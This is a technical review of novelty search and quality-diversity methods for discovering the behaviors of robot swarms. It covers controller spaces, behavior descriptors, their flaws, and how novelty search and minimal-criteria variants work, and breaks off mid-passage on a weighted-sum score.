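# Quality-diversity and novelty search for mapping the possible behaviors of robot swarms

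## Robots, controllers and the question of what a swarm can do

A robot swarm is a group of robots that act on local information, without a central controller directing each one. The robots are typically numerous, cheap and simple, and one alone achieves little. Thirty of them in a walled arena may gather in a cluster, scatter toward the edges or circle a common center. Roboticists call such a group-level pattern an emergent behavior because it arises from local interactions and is not programmed into any one robot.

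Most swarm engineers start with a desired pattern and look for a program that produces it. In a smaller body of work, dating from the late 2010s, researchers look for the whole range of patterns that a given kind of robot can produce. Their main tools are novelty search, an evolutionary search that rewards behavior unlike any it has already found, and quality-diversity, a family of methods for finding many different behaviors and a good controller for each.

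The controller is the rule or program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. It can be very small. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, write one as four numbers. Their robot has two wheels and a forward-facing sensor that outputs 1 when another robot stands in its line of sight and 0 otherwise. The four numbers, each between −1 and 1, set the left and right wheel speeds for each of the two readings. Researchers call this robot computation-free because it has no memory and does no calculation.

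The controller [0.2, 0.7, −0.5, −0.1] drives a robot forward in a leftward curve when no other robot is ahead, because the right wheel turns faster than the left. When another robot comes into view, both wheels reverse and the robot backs away. In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023), half of a simulated swarm used this controller and spread out away from the rest.

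### From capabilities to behaviors

The question about the whole range of patterns goes back to Brown, Turner and colleagues, in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (2018). They saw swarm research as focused on two problems, designing rules that produce a desired behavior and predicting what a group will do under given rules. They added a third problem that they believed nobody had tackled, which is to find out what collective behaviors can emerge given only the robots' capabilities.

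To make this exact they define a capability model C = ⟨S, M, A⟩, where S lists the robot's sensors, M its memory and processing resources, and A its actuators. The model leaves open how the robot uses these parts. All the controllers that the parts allow make up the controller space, U(C). A mapping then connects controllers to behaviors:

Φ : U(C) × E → B

Here E is the environment and B is the set of emergent behaviors. Design means choosing a behavior in B and looking for a controller that Φ maps to it. Prediction means evaluating Φ at one controller. Answering the new question means finding the image of Φ, which is the set of all behaviors that Φ gives for controllers in U(C).

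Brown and colleagues treat B as a set of patterns such as "aggregation". Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) use the same arrow in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, but their B is a space of behavior descriptors. A descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarizes what the swarm did in a run. The difference matters in practice because a search handles only the numbers, and a person turns them into named patterns afterwards.

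The controller space is usually enormous. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Kilobot, a small research robot with an infrared receiver, a light sensor and two vibrating motors. Its controller space contains every program that fits on its 32K microprocessor. They begin with the far simpler one-sensor robot described above and control it with a neural network of four weights, two for each wheel. A wheel with weights w and b has speed tanh(b) when the sensor reads 0 and tanh(w + b) when it reads 1, so choosing the four weights is equivalent to choosing four speeds strictly between −1 and 1.

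Adding a second type of robot raises the number of dimensions from four to nine, with eight wheel speeds and one number for the share of each type. In their 2023 work on such mixed swarms, Mattson and colleagues allowed speeds in steps of 0.1 and five different shares, which gives 21⁸ × 5, or about 1.89 × 10¹¹, possible swarms. Trying them all at a thousand simulations a second would take about six years.

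### Running and breeding controllers

Nobody has a formula for Φ, so researchers sample it by simulation. In the mixed-swarm experiments, each run starts with 24 robots at random positions and headings in an empty square arena. At every time step, each robot reads its sensor and sets its wheel speeds, and the simulator moves it. The run stops after 1,200 steps. The length of a run can determine which behavior it records. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, plot a run from random starting positions in which the robots settle into a rotating circle only after about 100 seconds, so a simulation that ended after 60 seconds would not have recorded the circle.

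An evolutionary search decides which controllers to simulate next, and its terms come from biology. The list of numbers that defines a controller is its genome, the controllers being tested at one time form a population, and the score each controller receives after its run is its fitness. Fitness usually measures how well the controller performs a stated task. Because the search needs only this score, it suits problems where nobody can write down an equation linking a controller to its outcome.

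The 2025 experiments by Mattson and colleagues are typical in scale. They start with 50 controllers drawn at random from U(C), each of which is simulated. Tournament selection then compares a few controllers at a time and picks the fittest as a parent. Crossover combines the genomes of two parents. A child might take the first two numbers from one parent and the last two from the other, so it drives like the first parent when it senses nobody and like the second when a robot is ahead. Mutation makes small random changes, so values absent from both parents can appear. The children form the next population, and the cycle repeats for 100 generations with a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.15. This produces a record of 5,000 controllers and their behaviors.

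If the task were aggregation, for example, this loop would select for ever tighter clusters and discard any other behaviors it found. Behavior discovery uses the same loop but bases a controller's fitness on whether its behavior is new to the archive, the stored record of earlier behaviors.

### Who has done the work

Military research bodies have funded or carried out much of this work. Brown and his co-authors did their 2018 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York. Brown later took the subject to the University of Utah, where the three papers with Mattson originated. According to the 2025 paper, the Utah lab was supported partly by STRONG, a US Army Research Laboratory program, and by civilian funders such as the National Science Foundation. The US Office of Naval Research funded Vega and Nowzari.

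*Evolving a Repertoire of Controllers for a Multi-function Swarm* (Engebråten, Moen and colleagues, 2018), from Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, develops a related idea with practical applications in mind. It uses MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method that divides behavior space into cells and keeps the best controller found for each, to build a repertoire of controllers from which a user can choose as preferences change. The two test applications were perimeter surveillance, which needs robots to explore, and network creation, which needs them to disperse without losing contact. A follow-up from FFI, *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, 2020), considers swarms that do several tasks at once, such as quadcopters that explore an area while serving as radio relays. It also examines how noise affects the behaviors that MAP-Elites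 records.

### What the robots could do, and what this swarm will do

A behavior map is the collection of behaviors found by a search, each with the controller or condition that produced it. This definition covers two quite different objects, and papers often switch between them without saying so.

A map over controllers fixes the environment and varies the controller, so a designer can see what robots of a given kind could do under some program or other. The one-sensor map of Brown and colleagues and the Utah group's maps are of this type. A map over scenarios fixes the controller and varies the starting positions, surroundings, faults and other agents, so an operator can see what a particular swarm will do.

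Φ takes an environment as well as a controller, but the discovery papers have mostly kept to one arena. Brown and colleagues left the effects of the arena's size and shape, and of the number of robots, to future work, and the 2025 paper still lists the effect of the environment among its plans. This omission matters because the set of possible behaviors depends on the environment, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one of the 2018 behaviors, in which robots slide along the walls, exists because the simulated arena has frictionless walls.

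Φ does not explicitly include the robots' starting positions, which simulators draw at random. If the same controller in the same arena can end in two different patterns depending on the start, then Φ is not strictly a function of controller and arena, and a single run records only one of those patterns.

Parts of a map over scenarios do exist. Mattson and colleagues (2023) held all eight wheel speeds fixed for one pair of controllers and changed only the share of robots using each controller, to show how the pattern at step 1,200 depends on the mix. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their control method in simulation under environmental disturbances, with failed robots and with swarms of 8 to 48. However, they mainly examined whether the swarm still did its job, which is narrower than listing everything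 it did.

Evidence gathered before deployment mostly concerns the map over scenarios, because by then somebody has already chosen a controller. Whoever must approve it, perhaps on the basis of an assurance case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use), needs to know what that controller does when a robot breaks down or the room is narrower than the simulated one. A list of behaviors that other controllers produce in an empty arena does not include this information.

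In principle, a map over controllers could at least rule behaviors out. If no controller in U(C) makes the robots pile up in a given arena, the chosen one does not either. But this inference needs a search that misses nothing, and each automated search in the mixed-swarm study examined about 5,000 of 1.89 × 10¹¹ swarms, roughly one in 38 million. Even a perfect search would rule out a behavior only for the arena and starting conditions it covered.

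The map over controllers matters more when the controller can change after approval. The physical robots in the 2025 study accept new controllers wirelessly from a central server, and FFI's repertoire is meant to let a user switch controllers. Approval for such a swarm has to cover a set of controllers, and each one needs its own map over scenarios.

### What counts as emergent

Brown and colleagues define an emergent behavior as a global pattern or structure that results from local interactions between agents. Mattson and Brown give a similar definition but add that the interactions take place in a particular environment. Jin and colleagues distinguish emergent behavior from collective behavior. They define collective behavior as anything a group of robots does jointly, whether a central computer directs it, a programmer scripts it or the robots organize themselves. Emergent behavior is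 collective behavior that comes from local perception, decentralized interaction and feedback with the environment, without being explicitly specified in any robot or central controller. They also count transitions between patterns as emergent, as when a formation narrows to pass through a corridor and then opens again.

All these definitions depend on how the pattern came about, which Vega and Nowzari argue an observer may be unable to see. Their example is six dots moving evenly around a circle. The dots might be parts of one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, in which case nothing has emerged. They might be separate objects that the same outside force carries around without any interaction, which they call nominal emergence. They might be robots that turn one way when a sensor detects a neighbor and the other way when it does not, which is weak emergence because each robot's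 motion depends on the others. Or they might be robots whose controller contains a target center and a rule for keeping their spacing. The trajectories are identical in all four cases, so two people watching the same system can disagree about the type of emergence, or about whether there is any, if they know different things about how it works.

Vega and Nowzari apply similar reasoning to the word "swarm" and propose a checklist: several similar agents, a recognizable group behavior, individual agency, local interactions and no leader. The robots with the simple sensor meet these criteria, but those with the built-in center do not, because their program already describes the circle. Because the agents must be similar, a swarm with two types of agent, of the kind Mattson, Clark and Brown studied, would count as two interacting swarms, although Vega and Nowzari concede that this is a semantic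 choice.

The dispute matters less for behavior mapping. Vega and Nowzari's argument is strongest for an outsider who sees only trajectories, whereas a researcher who runs a search can inspect every controller. A controller made of four wheel speeds is too simple to contain a hidden description of a circle, but the problem returns with richer controllers. In the formation task of Jin and colleagues, each robot's velocity includes a weighted pull from a shape field. This seems close to writing the formation into the robot, yet they class the result as emergent. An operator may not need to settle whether a pattern is emergent, because a swarm can block a doorway whatever the pattern's origin. Collective behavior in the broad sense is therefore the safer thing to map.

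Where one behavior ends and another begins still depends partly on the observer. Brown and colleagues accept that emergent behaviors will always be in some sense "relative to the eye of the beholder", and researchers do use the same names differently. Brown and colleagues' 2018 definitions reserve "cyclic pursuit" for robots revolving in a perfect, evenly spaced circle and use "milling" for robots that chase one another around without ever forming one. Vega and Nowzari's formula for milling requires a perfect circle. The six dots are therefore in cyclic pursuit by the 2018 definitions, but by Vega and Nowzari's measures they are milling and, because the spacing is even, also "diffusing".

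## Choosing the numbers that describe a collective behavior

Once a run has ended, every later step uses only its behavior descriptor. If two patterns that look different have the same descriptor, novelty search treats the second as a repeat, MAP-Elites assigns both to one cell, and the finished map may omit one.

### Polarization and rotation

The best-known descriptors for moving groups come from research on flocks and fish schools, which borrowed the order parameter from physics. The review *Collective motion* (2010) describes an order parameter in physics as a variable whose change marks a transition between phases. For a swarm, it is a single number that measures how strongly the group shows one kind of order, such as a common heading.

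In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated points that all move at the same speed. At each step, every point takes the average heading of its neighbors, with a random error added. To measure the result, they averaged the velocities of all the points and divided by the common speed. The length of this average is about 0 when headings are random and about 1 when all the points move the same way. Researchers now call it polarization:

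P = (1/N) |Σ v̂ᵢ|

N is the number of robots, and v̂ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction robot i is moving. Opposite arrows cancel and parallel ones add up.

A rotating ring has a polarization of 0 because its headings cancel. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, therefore added a second number for their simulated fish, the angular momentum about the group's center. The version that Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013), in *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish*, applied to real fish is:

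M = (1/N) |Σ r̂ᵢ × v̂ᵢ|

Here r̂ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 from the group's center toward robot i. On a flat floor, the cross product r̂ᵢ × v̂ᵢ is a single number. It is +1 for a robot circling the center counterclockwise, −1 for one circling clockwise, and 0 for one driving straight toward or away from the center.

Tunstrøm and colleagues called a school polarized when P was above 0.65 and M below 0.35, milling when M was above 0.65 and P below 0.35, and a swarm when both were below 0.35. *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* uses the same cut-offs. With these cut-offs, the golden shiners that Tunstrøm and colleagues filmed spent between 31% and 44% of their time in none of the three states.

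For example, suppose four robots start at the east, north, west and south points of a circle and move counterclockwise around it at equal speed. The eastern robot heads north, the northern one west, the western one south and the southern one east. The headings cancel, so P = 0. Each robot adds 1 to the sum for rotation, so M = 1.

If all four head east instead, P = 1 and M = 0. The northern robot's clockwise motion about the center cancels the southern robot's counterclockwise motion, and the other two contribute nothing to M.

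If the eastern and western robots circle counterclockwise while the northern and southern ones circle clockwise, the eastern robot heads north and the western one south. The other two also head in opposite directions, so P = 0. M is also 0, because two robots contribute +1 and two contribute −1. A large disordered crowd scores close to 0 on both measures too, so a search that used only these two numbers would group orderly two-way circling with disorder.

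The result depends on which robots go which way. If the two counterclockwise robots are the eastern and northern ones, P is 0.71 at that moment, high enough to count as polarized. It then swings between 0.71 and 0 as the robots go around. Averaging the absolute values of the cross products would reveal the two-way circle, because the average is 1 for the circle and about 0.64 for random headings.

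Small changes to a formula can also change the measured value. The formula printed by Couzin and colleagues uses the full distance from the center instead of r̂ᵢ, but their stated range of 0 to 1 is guaranteed only for arrows of length 1. *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish*, from 2026, scales each cross product to length 1 before adding them. For robots spiraling inward with headings 10 degrees off the line to the center, the usual formula gives a rotation of 0.17, while the 2026 formula gives 1.

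Both order parameters also need a heading for every robot, and a robot that barely moves has no reliable one. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026), robots below a minimum speed contribute zero. For one platform's onboard measurements, that minimum was close to the swarm's median speed, so P and M depended heavily on the exact threshold. The researchers therefore left both out of the results for those data.

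### Brown's five features

Tunstrøm and colleagues note that polarization and rotation omit the group's density, its average speed and its distance from the boundary. In 2018, Brown and colleagues used five features to describe their one-sensor robots, covering some of these properties. In the formulas below, vᵢ is a robot's velocity, dᵢ is the vector from the swarm's center of mass to the robot, and d̄ is the average length of those vectors. R is the distance from the center of the arena to a corner.

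| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ‖ | How fast the robots move |
| Angular momentum | (1/RN) Σ vᵢ × dᵢ | Rotation, with distant robots counting for more |
| Radial variance | (1/R²N) Σ (‖dᵢ‖ − d̄)² | Departure from a ring |
| Scatter | (1/R²N) Σ ‖dᵢ‖² | Spread around the center |
| Group rotation | (1/N) Σ vᵢ × dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ | Rotation, with distance ignored |

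The descriptor contains each feature's average over the last 100 time steps. Mattson and Brown's 2023 reprint of the table has an extra factor of 1/R in the formula for group rotation. The original arena is 50 robot diameters wide, so R is about 35, and the factor would shrink a group rotation of 1 to 0.03. A search that used the reprinted formula would hardly respond to group rotation.

Group rotation resembles M but has no absolute value, so clockwise and counterclockwise circles have opposite signs and lie far apart in behavior space. It also uses real velocities, so a ring turning at half speed scores half as much. Brown and colleagues found that group rotation and angular momentum were highly correlated. A distance computed from correlated features tends to count the same property twice, so a search driven by all five features may weight rotation more heavily than its designers intended.

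None of Brown's five features measures whether the robots share a heading. The four robots that all head east have the same average speed, radial variance and scatter as the four in the two-way circle, and both groups have zero angular momentum and zero group rotation. Polarization distinguishes the two groups. Brown's features, however, can distinguish the two-way circle from a disordered crowd, because the circle has no radial variance. The 2018 search reported no flocking, but this is only weak evidence that one-sensor robots cannot flock, because the descriptor would not have rewarded a flock for its common heading.

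Behavior names defined by these numbers have the same gaps. In their example of the six dots, Vega and Nowzari define milling by an average speed above zero and a "circliness" of zero. Circliness is the difference between the farthest and nearest robots' distances from the center, divided by the nearest distance. All three arrangements of the four robots meet this definition, including the one in which the robots all drive east.

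### Descriptors for one task and for any task

When a swarm has a task, designers usually describe its behavior with quantities related to that task. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) wanted seven simulated robots to gather in a walled 3 m by 3 m arena. One descriptor was the robots' average distance from their center of mass, and another was the number of clusters. They counted robots less than 25 cm apart as one cluster. They sampled each quantity every five seconds for 250 seconds, which gave 50 numbers per descriptor. A third descriptor joined the two lists.

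The best controllers found with each single descriptor performed about equally well, but they made the robots behave differently. When the descriptor was distance from the center, the search often found controllers that used the walls. In one, the robots drove to a wall, followed it for a while and then left on curves that crossed the middle of the arena, where they met. When the descriptor was the number of clusters, the robots followed one another in circles until they formed a single moving file.

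More recent work still picks features this way. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) uses average speed, grouping, floor coverage and two measures of how robots travel between colored patches. Together, these features give 23 numbers at every time step, though the patch measures are meaningless in an arena without patches.

Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, looked for measures that need no knowledge of the task. They proposed using the sensor readings and motor commands that every robot already has.

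In the combined state count, the program rounds each of these values to low, medium or high at every time step. Each combination of rounded values is a state. The program adds up the time that robots spend in each state, regardless of which robot it was, and divides by the size of the swarm. It then drops states that account for less than 1% of the time. The distance between two runs with counts m₁ and m₂ is:

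D = Σ |m₁(s) − m₂(s)| / Σ (m₁(s) + m₂(s))

Both sums run over every state s that occurs in either run. Suppose one swarm spends 80% of its time in state A and 20% in state B, while another spends 50% in A and 50% in C. The differences are 30, 20 and 50, which add up to 100, and the four percentages add up to 200, so D = 100/200 = 0.5. Two runs with no state in common are always at distance 1, however similar their states are. Gomes and Christensen suspect this is why the measure was the weaker of the two.

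Their other measure, the sampled average state, averages each sensor and motor value over all the robots within a time window. The averages from successive windows form the descriptor, and the distance between two descriptors is the sum of their absolute differences. Averaging hides differences between robots, so a swarm with half its robots parked and half at full speed has the same average speed as one in which they all drive at half speed. Gomes and Christensen warn that the average may be meaningless when robots do different jobs at the same time.

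They compared these measures with hand-picked descriptors on the gathering task and on a harder task in which three robots had to share a single charging station. In the gathering task, the hand-picked descriptor ended up better than only the state count. In the charging task it performed best, but every search that used novelty beat ordinary fitness-based evolution. However, the score that guided these searches was 70% novelty and 30% task fitness. Mattson and Brown point out that earlier work found generic descriptors most useful when combined with a task objective, which behavior discovery lacks.

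The state count also works poorly for computation-free robots, because each controller for the one-sensor robot produces only two states. Two controllers whose speeds round to different levels share no states, so the measured distance between them is the maximum, even if both swarms form the same circle.

In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) derived behavior features from a formal description of the robots and their environment. In three simulated tasks, these features performed about as well as task-specific ones. Other researchers have since trained neural networks to compute behavior features from images of a run.

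### When different behaviors share a descriptor

Six robots in a ring of radius one meter have the same average distance from their center as six robots in two tight clumps of three, two meters apart. Researchers use the term conflation when visibly different behaviors have the same or nearly the same descriptor. Counting clusters would separate these two patterns, because the ring has six clusters and the other pattern has two, but it would conflate others, such as a long line and a compact huddle.

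A descriptor has to treat some different behaviors as the same, because no two runs are identical and every run would count as new if the descriptor recorded every difference. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen note that merging behaviors leaves a smaller space to explore, but a new behavior whose descriptor values resemble those of an old one may drop out of the population before it can lead to other behaviors.

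Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured both effects in an artificial problem without robots. Each candidate was a point on a 100 × 100 grid. The search started at (0, 0) and had to reach the opposite corner, (99, 99), by small random changes. When the descriptor was the point's position, novelty search needed an average of 63,440 evaluations.

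They then gave the same descriptor to points that mirror each other across the diagonal from start to goal, such as (20, 70) and (70, 20). Those points are equally well placed to reach the goal, so exploring both is wasteful, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Next they folded the grid across the other diagonal. This made the behavior space just as small, but gave the goal the same descriptor as the start. Only 6 of 70 searches found the goal within two million evaluations.

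Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that merging candidates helps when they have similar prospects of producing good descendants. Calling descendants good requires a goal, and a map of behaviors has none, so whether a merge is harmless depends on who will use the map. A biologist listing patterns could treat clockwise and counterclockwise circles as one behavior, but an operator whose robots share a one-way corridor would need to distinguish them.

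Too much detail in a descriptor can also hinder the search. When Kistemaker and Whiteson added three irrelevant points to each candidate and its descriptor, 29 of 70 searches failed. But a long descriptor does not always slow the search. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen used lists of 50 numbers, which worked because robots cannot jump across the arena. Each number therefore limits the next, and the lists that can occur fill only a small part of the descriptor space.

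It is hard to guess which case applies. In simulated mazes, Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a descriptor that recorded only a robot's final position with one that recorded eight positions along its route. The final-position descriptor was better in one maze, no different in another and much worse in a third, and they could only speculate about why it did worse there.

### The 2026 comparison

In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) tested whether published features can distinguish familiar behaviors. They simulated two kinds of flocking (the Vicsek model and the older Reynolds "boids" model), aggregation, dispersion and two kinds of random walk. They ran each of these six behaviors 50 times in each of three settings: 40 robots in a bounded arena, 30 in the same arena, and 40 in an arena where a robot that leaves on one side reappears on the other. They discarded the first 250 steps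 of every run.

From these runs they computed four feature sets, which they labeled by first author and year. They compared behaviors using cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the two measures of Gomes and Christensen. They also trained a self-organizing map, a neural network that places similar inputs near one another on a grid, to classify the behavior from five consecutive time steps.

| Feature set | What it records | Accuracy on unseen samples |
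|---|---|---|
| Alharthi2022 | Eight numbers for the swarm, including its largest radius and average local density | 44.2% |
| Gomes2013 | Position and velocity of each robot | 49.4% |
| Yang2023 | Six numbers for the swarm, including collisions, stragglers and subgroups | 45.5% |
| Gharbi2023 | Shortest distances between neighbors | 34.5% |

No set of features reached 50% accuracy, but the features do carry information, since guessing among six equally common behaviors would be right about 17% of the time. Accuracy on the training samples was also below 60%, which suggests that a shortage of data was not the main problem. Some of the errors are understandable, such as mistaking one kind of flocking for the other, but the map also confused aggregation with dispersion.

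The similarity scores had the same fault. With the Alharthi2022 features and cosine similarity, where 1 means identical, aggregation and dispersion scored 0.86, higher than the two kinds of flocking, which scored 0.83. Cosine similarity compares the proportions among the features and ignores their size, so (2, 4) and (20, 40) count as identical. This may be partly why a tight group and a spread-out one scored as so similar.

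The results varied with the measure. With the combined state count, the Alharthi2022 features clearly separated aggregation from flocking. But with the Gomes2013 features, the same count gave a distance of only 0.02 between aggregation and dispersion, less than the 0.08 between the two kinds of flocking. Jesus and Kuckling conclude that the scores depend at least as much on the measure as on the behaviors, and that measures designed for swarms seem to work better than standard ones.

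The robots were simplified to massless points moving at constant speed in an empty space. On real robots, speed would help tell behaviors apart, because a settled cluster is slow and a flock is fast. The empty space hurt the Gharbi2023 set most, because that set was designed to use features of the environment and only the distances between robots remained. Gomes and Christensen designed their measures for sensor readings, but the Gomes2013 set contained positions and velocities instead. The classifier also received only half a second of motion at a time, much less than a person would watch before naming a behavior.

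Because of these conditions, the accuracy figures are a poor predictor for any particular robot. The confusion between aggregation and dispersion is a more serious problem, because an empty arena with six textbook behaviors should be an easy case. Jesus and Kuckling did not run a search, so they did not measure how many behaviors a map would miss because of this confusion.

### Checks before a search

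About 20 recorded runs are enough to test a descriptor before using it in thousands of simulations. A person watches the runs and marks pairs as the same behavior or different ones. The distances between descriptors should be clearly smaller for "same" pairs than for "different" pairs. Some pairs should come from one controller started from different positions, to show how much of the distance is due to chance. The test has to use the same distance measure as the search, because a feature set that passes with one measure can fail with another.

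A descriptor's ability to distinguish opposite behaviors is worth testing separately, and the test doesn't require a simulator. A researcher can write down positions and velocities by hand, as with the four robots above, and compute the descriptor from them. Contraction and expansion are a good pair to test. If two swarms are the same size but one is contracting and the other expanding, all five of Brown's features have identical values at that moment. The descriptor can then distinguish the swarms only by their final spread, unless it also includes the robots' average speed away from the center.

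A descriptor's value can change with swarm size even when the pattern stays the same. For random headings, polarization averages roughly 0.89/√N, or 0.33 for 7 robots, 0.16 for 30 and 0.05 for 300, so a small disordered swarm can look partly aligned. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen divide the number of clusters by the number of robots, so a single cluster scores 0.14 in a swarm of 7 and 0.03 in a swarm of 30. The pattern itself may also change with size. Groups of 30 golden shiners were polarized 57% of the time, and groups of 300 only 5%. Watching the runs can help show whether the behavior changed or only the score did.

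The time window is the last thing to vary. A swarm that circles clockwise for 50 steps and then counterclockwise for 50 has an average group rotation of about 0 over the 100 steps, the same as a swarm that never circles. Gomes and Christensen found that splitting the run into 50 windows did significantly better than using one in the charging task, but splitting it made no significant difference in gathering. They suspect that charging needs more windows because the robots must do things in sequence. If the descriptor changes when the window moves later in the run, the swarm may not have settled yet, and the simulation should run for longer.

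## Searching for new behavior instead of better performance

Once a researcher has chosen a descriptor and a distance measure, novelty search can score each controller by how far its descriptor lies from those of other controllers. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced the method in 2008 and tested it on single robots, for example in mazes. Gomes and colleagues believed their 2013 study was the first to apply it to robot swarms.

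### One generation, step by step

Each generation starts with a simulation of every controller in the population. Researchers often run each controller ten times from different starting positions and average the ten descriptors. The program then compares each descriptor with the others in the current population and in the archive, and computes the controller's novelty:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

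Here x is the controller's descriptor, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbor, and dist is usually the straight-line distance. Novelty is therefore the average distance to the k most similar behaviors. The program adds some of the new descriptors to the archive, favors the controllers with the highest novelty as parents, and varies their genomes to produce the next population.

Suppose the descriptor is a single number, the archive holds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and k = 2. For brevity, this example ignores the rest of the population. A candidate at 0.15 is 0.05 away from both 0.1 and 0.2, so its novelty is 0.05. A candidate at 0.5 is 0.3 away from both 0.2 and 0.8, so its novelty is 0.3 and it is much more likely to become a parent.

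This advantage is temporary. If the program stores 0.5, the next controller with the same descriptor has neighbors at distances 0 and 0.3 and scores only 0.15. Once the archive also contains 0.52, a third such controller scores 0.01. A candidate at 0.9 now scores 0.24, so selection shifts toward the upper end of the range.

The numbering of the neighbors can cause a programming error. Kaiser and Hamann, in *Evolution of Diverse Swarm Behaviors with Minimal Surprise* (2020), write the sum from 0 to k − 1. This gives the same average if neighbor 0 is the nearest other behavior. But a program that searches the current population will also find the candidate itself, at distance 0. If the program counts it as a neighbor, the candidate at 0.5 scores 0.15 instead of 0.3.

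Some programs archive every behavior whose novelty exceeds a threshold. Others, including the one Gomes and colleagues used, give each controller a 2% chance of entering the archive. Kaiser and Hamann explain that the choice is random because always storing the most novel behaviors can cut short the search around them. In the example, storing 0.5 immediately halves the score of any child that behaves like its parent.

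The archive is also an incomplete record, because behaviors are chosen for it at random. Gomes and colleagues evolved 200 controllers for 250 generations for one task, so about 1,000 of the 50,000 behaviors in a run entered the archive. Anyone who wants a map has to save the other 49,000 separately.

### Deception

Evolution guided by fitness works well when each small gain in the task score is a step toward the solution. A task is deceptive when such gains lead away from the solution. For example, a robot might have to reach a point behind a long wall and score higher the closer it ends up. A controller that drives straight at the wall outscores one that starts on the detour, so evolution produces more controllers that press the robot against the wall. A related difficulty, the bootstrap problem, arises when nearly every early controller fails equally badly, so the scores give evolution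 no direction.

Novelty search can avoid both problems because it does not use the task score. Once several recorded controllers have stopped at the wall, another that stops there has little novelty. A controller that drives off sideways has more, even though it ends up farther from the goal.

Gomes and colleagues built a swarm task with this difficulty. Five simulated robots shared a charging station in the middle of a walled arena, and only one robot could fit on it at a time. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 per second with its motors off and 10 at full speed. The simulation lasted 250 seconds, but a robot that never charged ran out of energy within 200. To survive, the robots had to find the station and take turns using it.

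The share of robots alive at the end made up 90% of the task score, and the robots' average energy made up the other 10%. Gomes and colleagues added the energy term because only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. Without that term, almost the whole first generation would have scored zero.

The energy term also pushed the search in the wrong direction. By their formula, a swarm that drives at full speed and never charges scores 0.02, while one that stands still scores 0.04. Evolution could therefore raise the score by slowing the robots down, but slow robots seldom find the station. Some runs got stuck with robots that hardly moved. Others ended with one robot parked on the station while the other four ran out of energy, which scores a little over 0.2.

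All the searches used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Gomes and colleagues ran each search 30 times for 400 generations. Fitness-based evolution came close to the maximum score in 10 runs, but in another 10 it never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. Novelty search consistently found controllers with four or five survivors. As a baseline, they ran evolution with randomly assigned scores, and it never reached a task score of 0.2.

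Novelty search still relied on knowledge of the task, because its descriptor used almost the same quantities as the task score: the share of robots that survived and the average energy of the living robots. The search rewarded new combinations of these quantities instead of high values, so a controller that kept two robots alive with unusually low energy could become a parent. The experiment is good evidence against optimizing a misleading score, but it does not show that novelty search can solve a task when the descriptor is chosen without knowledge of that task.

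The best controllers from both methods shared the charging station in similar ways. After charging, a robot would wander off, circle the station or wait nearby until its energy ran low. Novelty search covered more combinations of energy and survival, but Gomes and colleagues traced much of the extra variety to different energy thresholds for entering and leaving the station. Two swarms that differ mainly in these thresholds may look the same to a person watching, so a wide spread of descriptors can exaggerate how varied the behaviors are.

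Novelty search also found simpler networks. The starting networks had 107 neurons and connections in total. Among controllers with a task score above 0.9, the simplest averaged 134 neurons and connections after novelty search and 146 after fitness-based evolution. Gomes and colleagues suggest that fitness-based evolution soon settles on whatever structure its first good controllers have. A third of the fitness-based runs never came near 0.9, so the average of 146 must come from the more successful runs.

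### Keeping the search near useful behavior

When Gomes and colleagues added the robots' average speed and their distance from the station to the descriptor, novelty search did significantly worse. It found many combinations of speed and distance, but in almost all of them at most one robot survived. Robots can move at a new speed or die in a new place without learning to share a charger, so the search mostly varied the features that were easiest to change.

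One benefit of the longer descriptor was that its best solutions more often saved energy by waiting near the station. With the shorter descriptor, the search could not distinguish a waiting robot from a wandering one if their survival and energy were the same.

To make better use of the runs, Gomes and colleagues tried two ways of bringing the task score back into the search. One builds on minimal criteria, a variant of novelty search that Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010. In this variant, a controller must meet a fixed standard before it can reproduce. If no early controller meets the standard, the search is effectively random. In the charging task, requiring at least one robot to survive would admit only about two of the first 200 controllers.

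Progressive minimal criteria avoid this by starting with a standard of zero and raising it as the population improves. In each generation, the program finds the median task score. If the median is above the current standard, the standard moves a quarter of the way toward it:

new standard = old standard + 0.25 × (median − old standard)

If the standard is 0.20 and the median is 0.40, the standard rises to 0.25. If the median later falls, the standard does not change. Controllers below the standard receive a score of zero, and the rest are ranked on novelty alone. A controller with a task score of 0.26 can therefore rank above one with 0.90 if its behavior is more unusual.

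The other remedy, which Cuccu and Gomez proposed in 2011, is a weighted sum. The program rescales novelty and fitness so that each runs from 0 to 1 within the current population, and then computes:

score = (1 − w) × fitness + w × novelty

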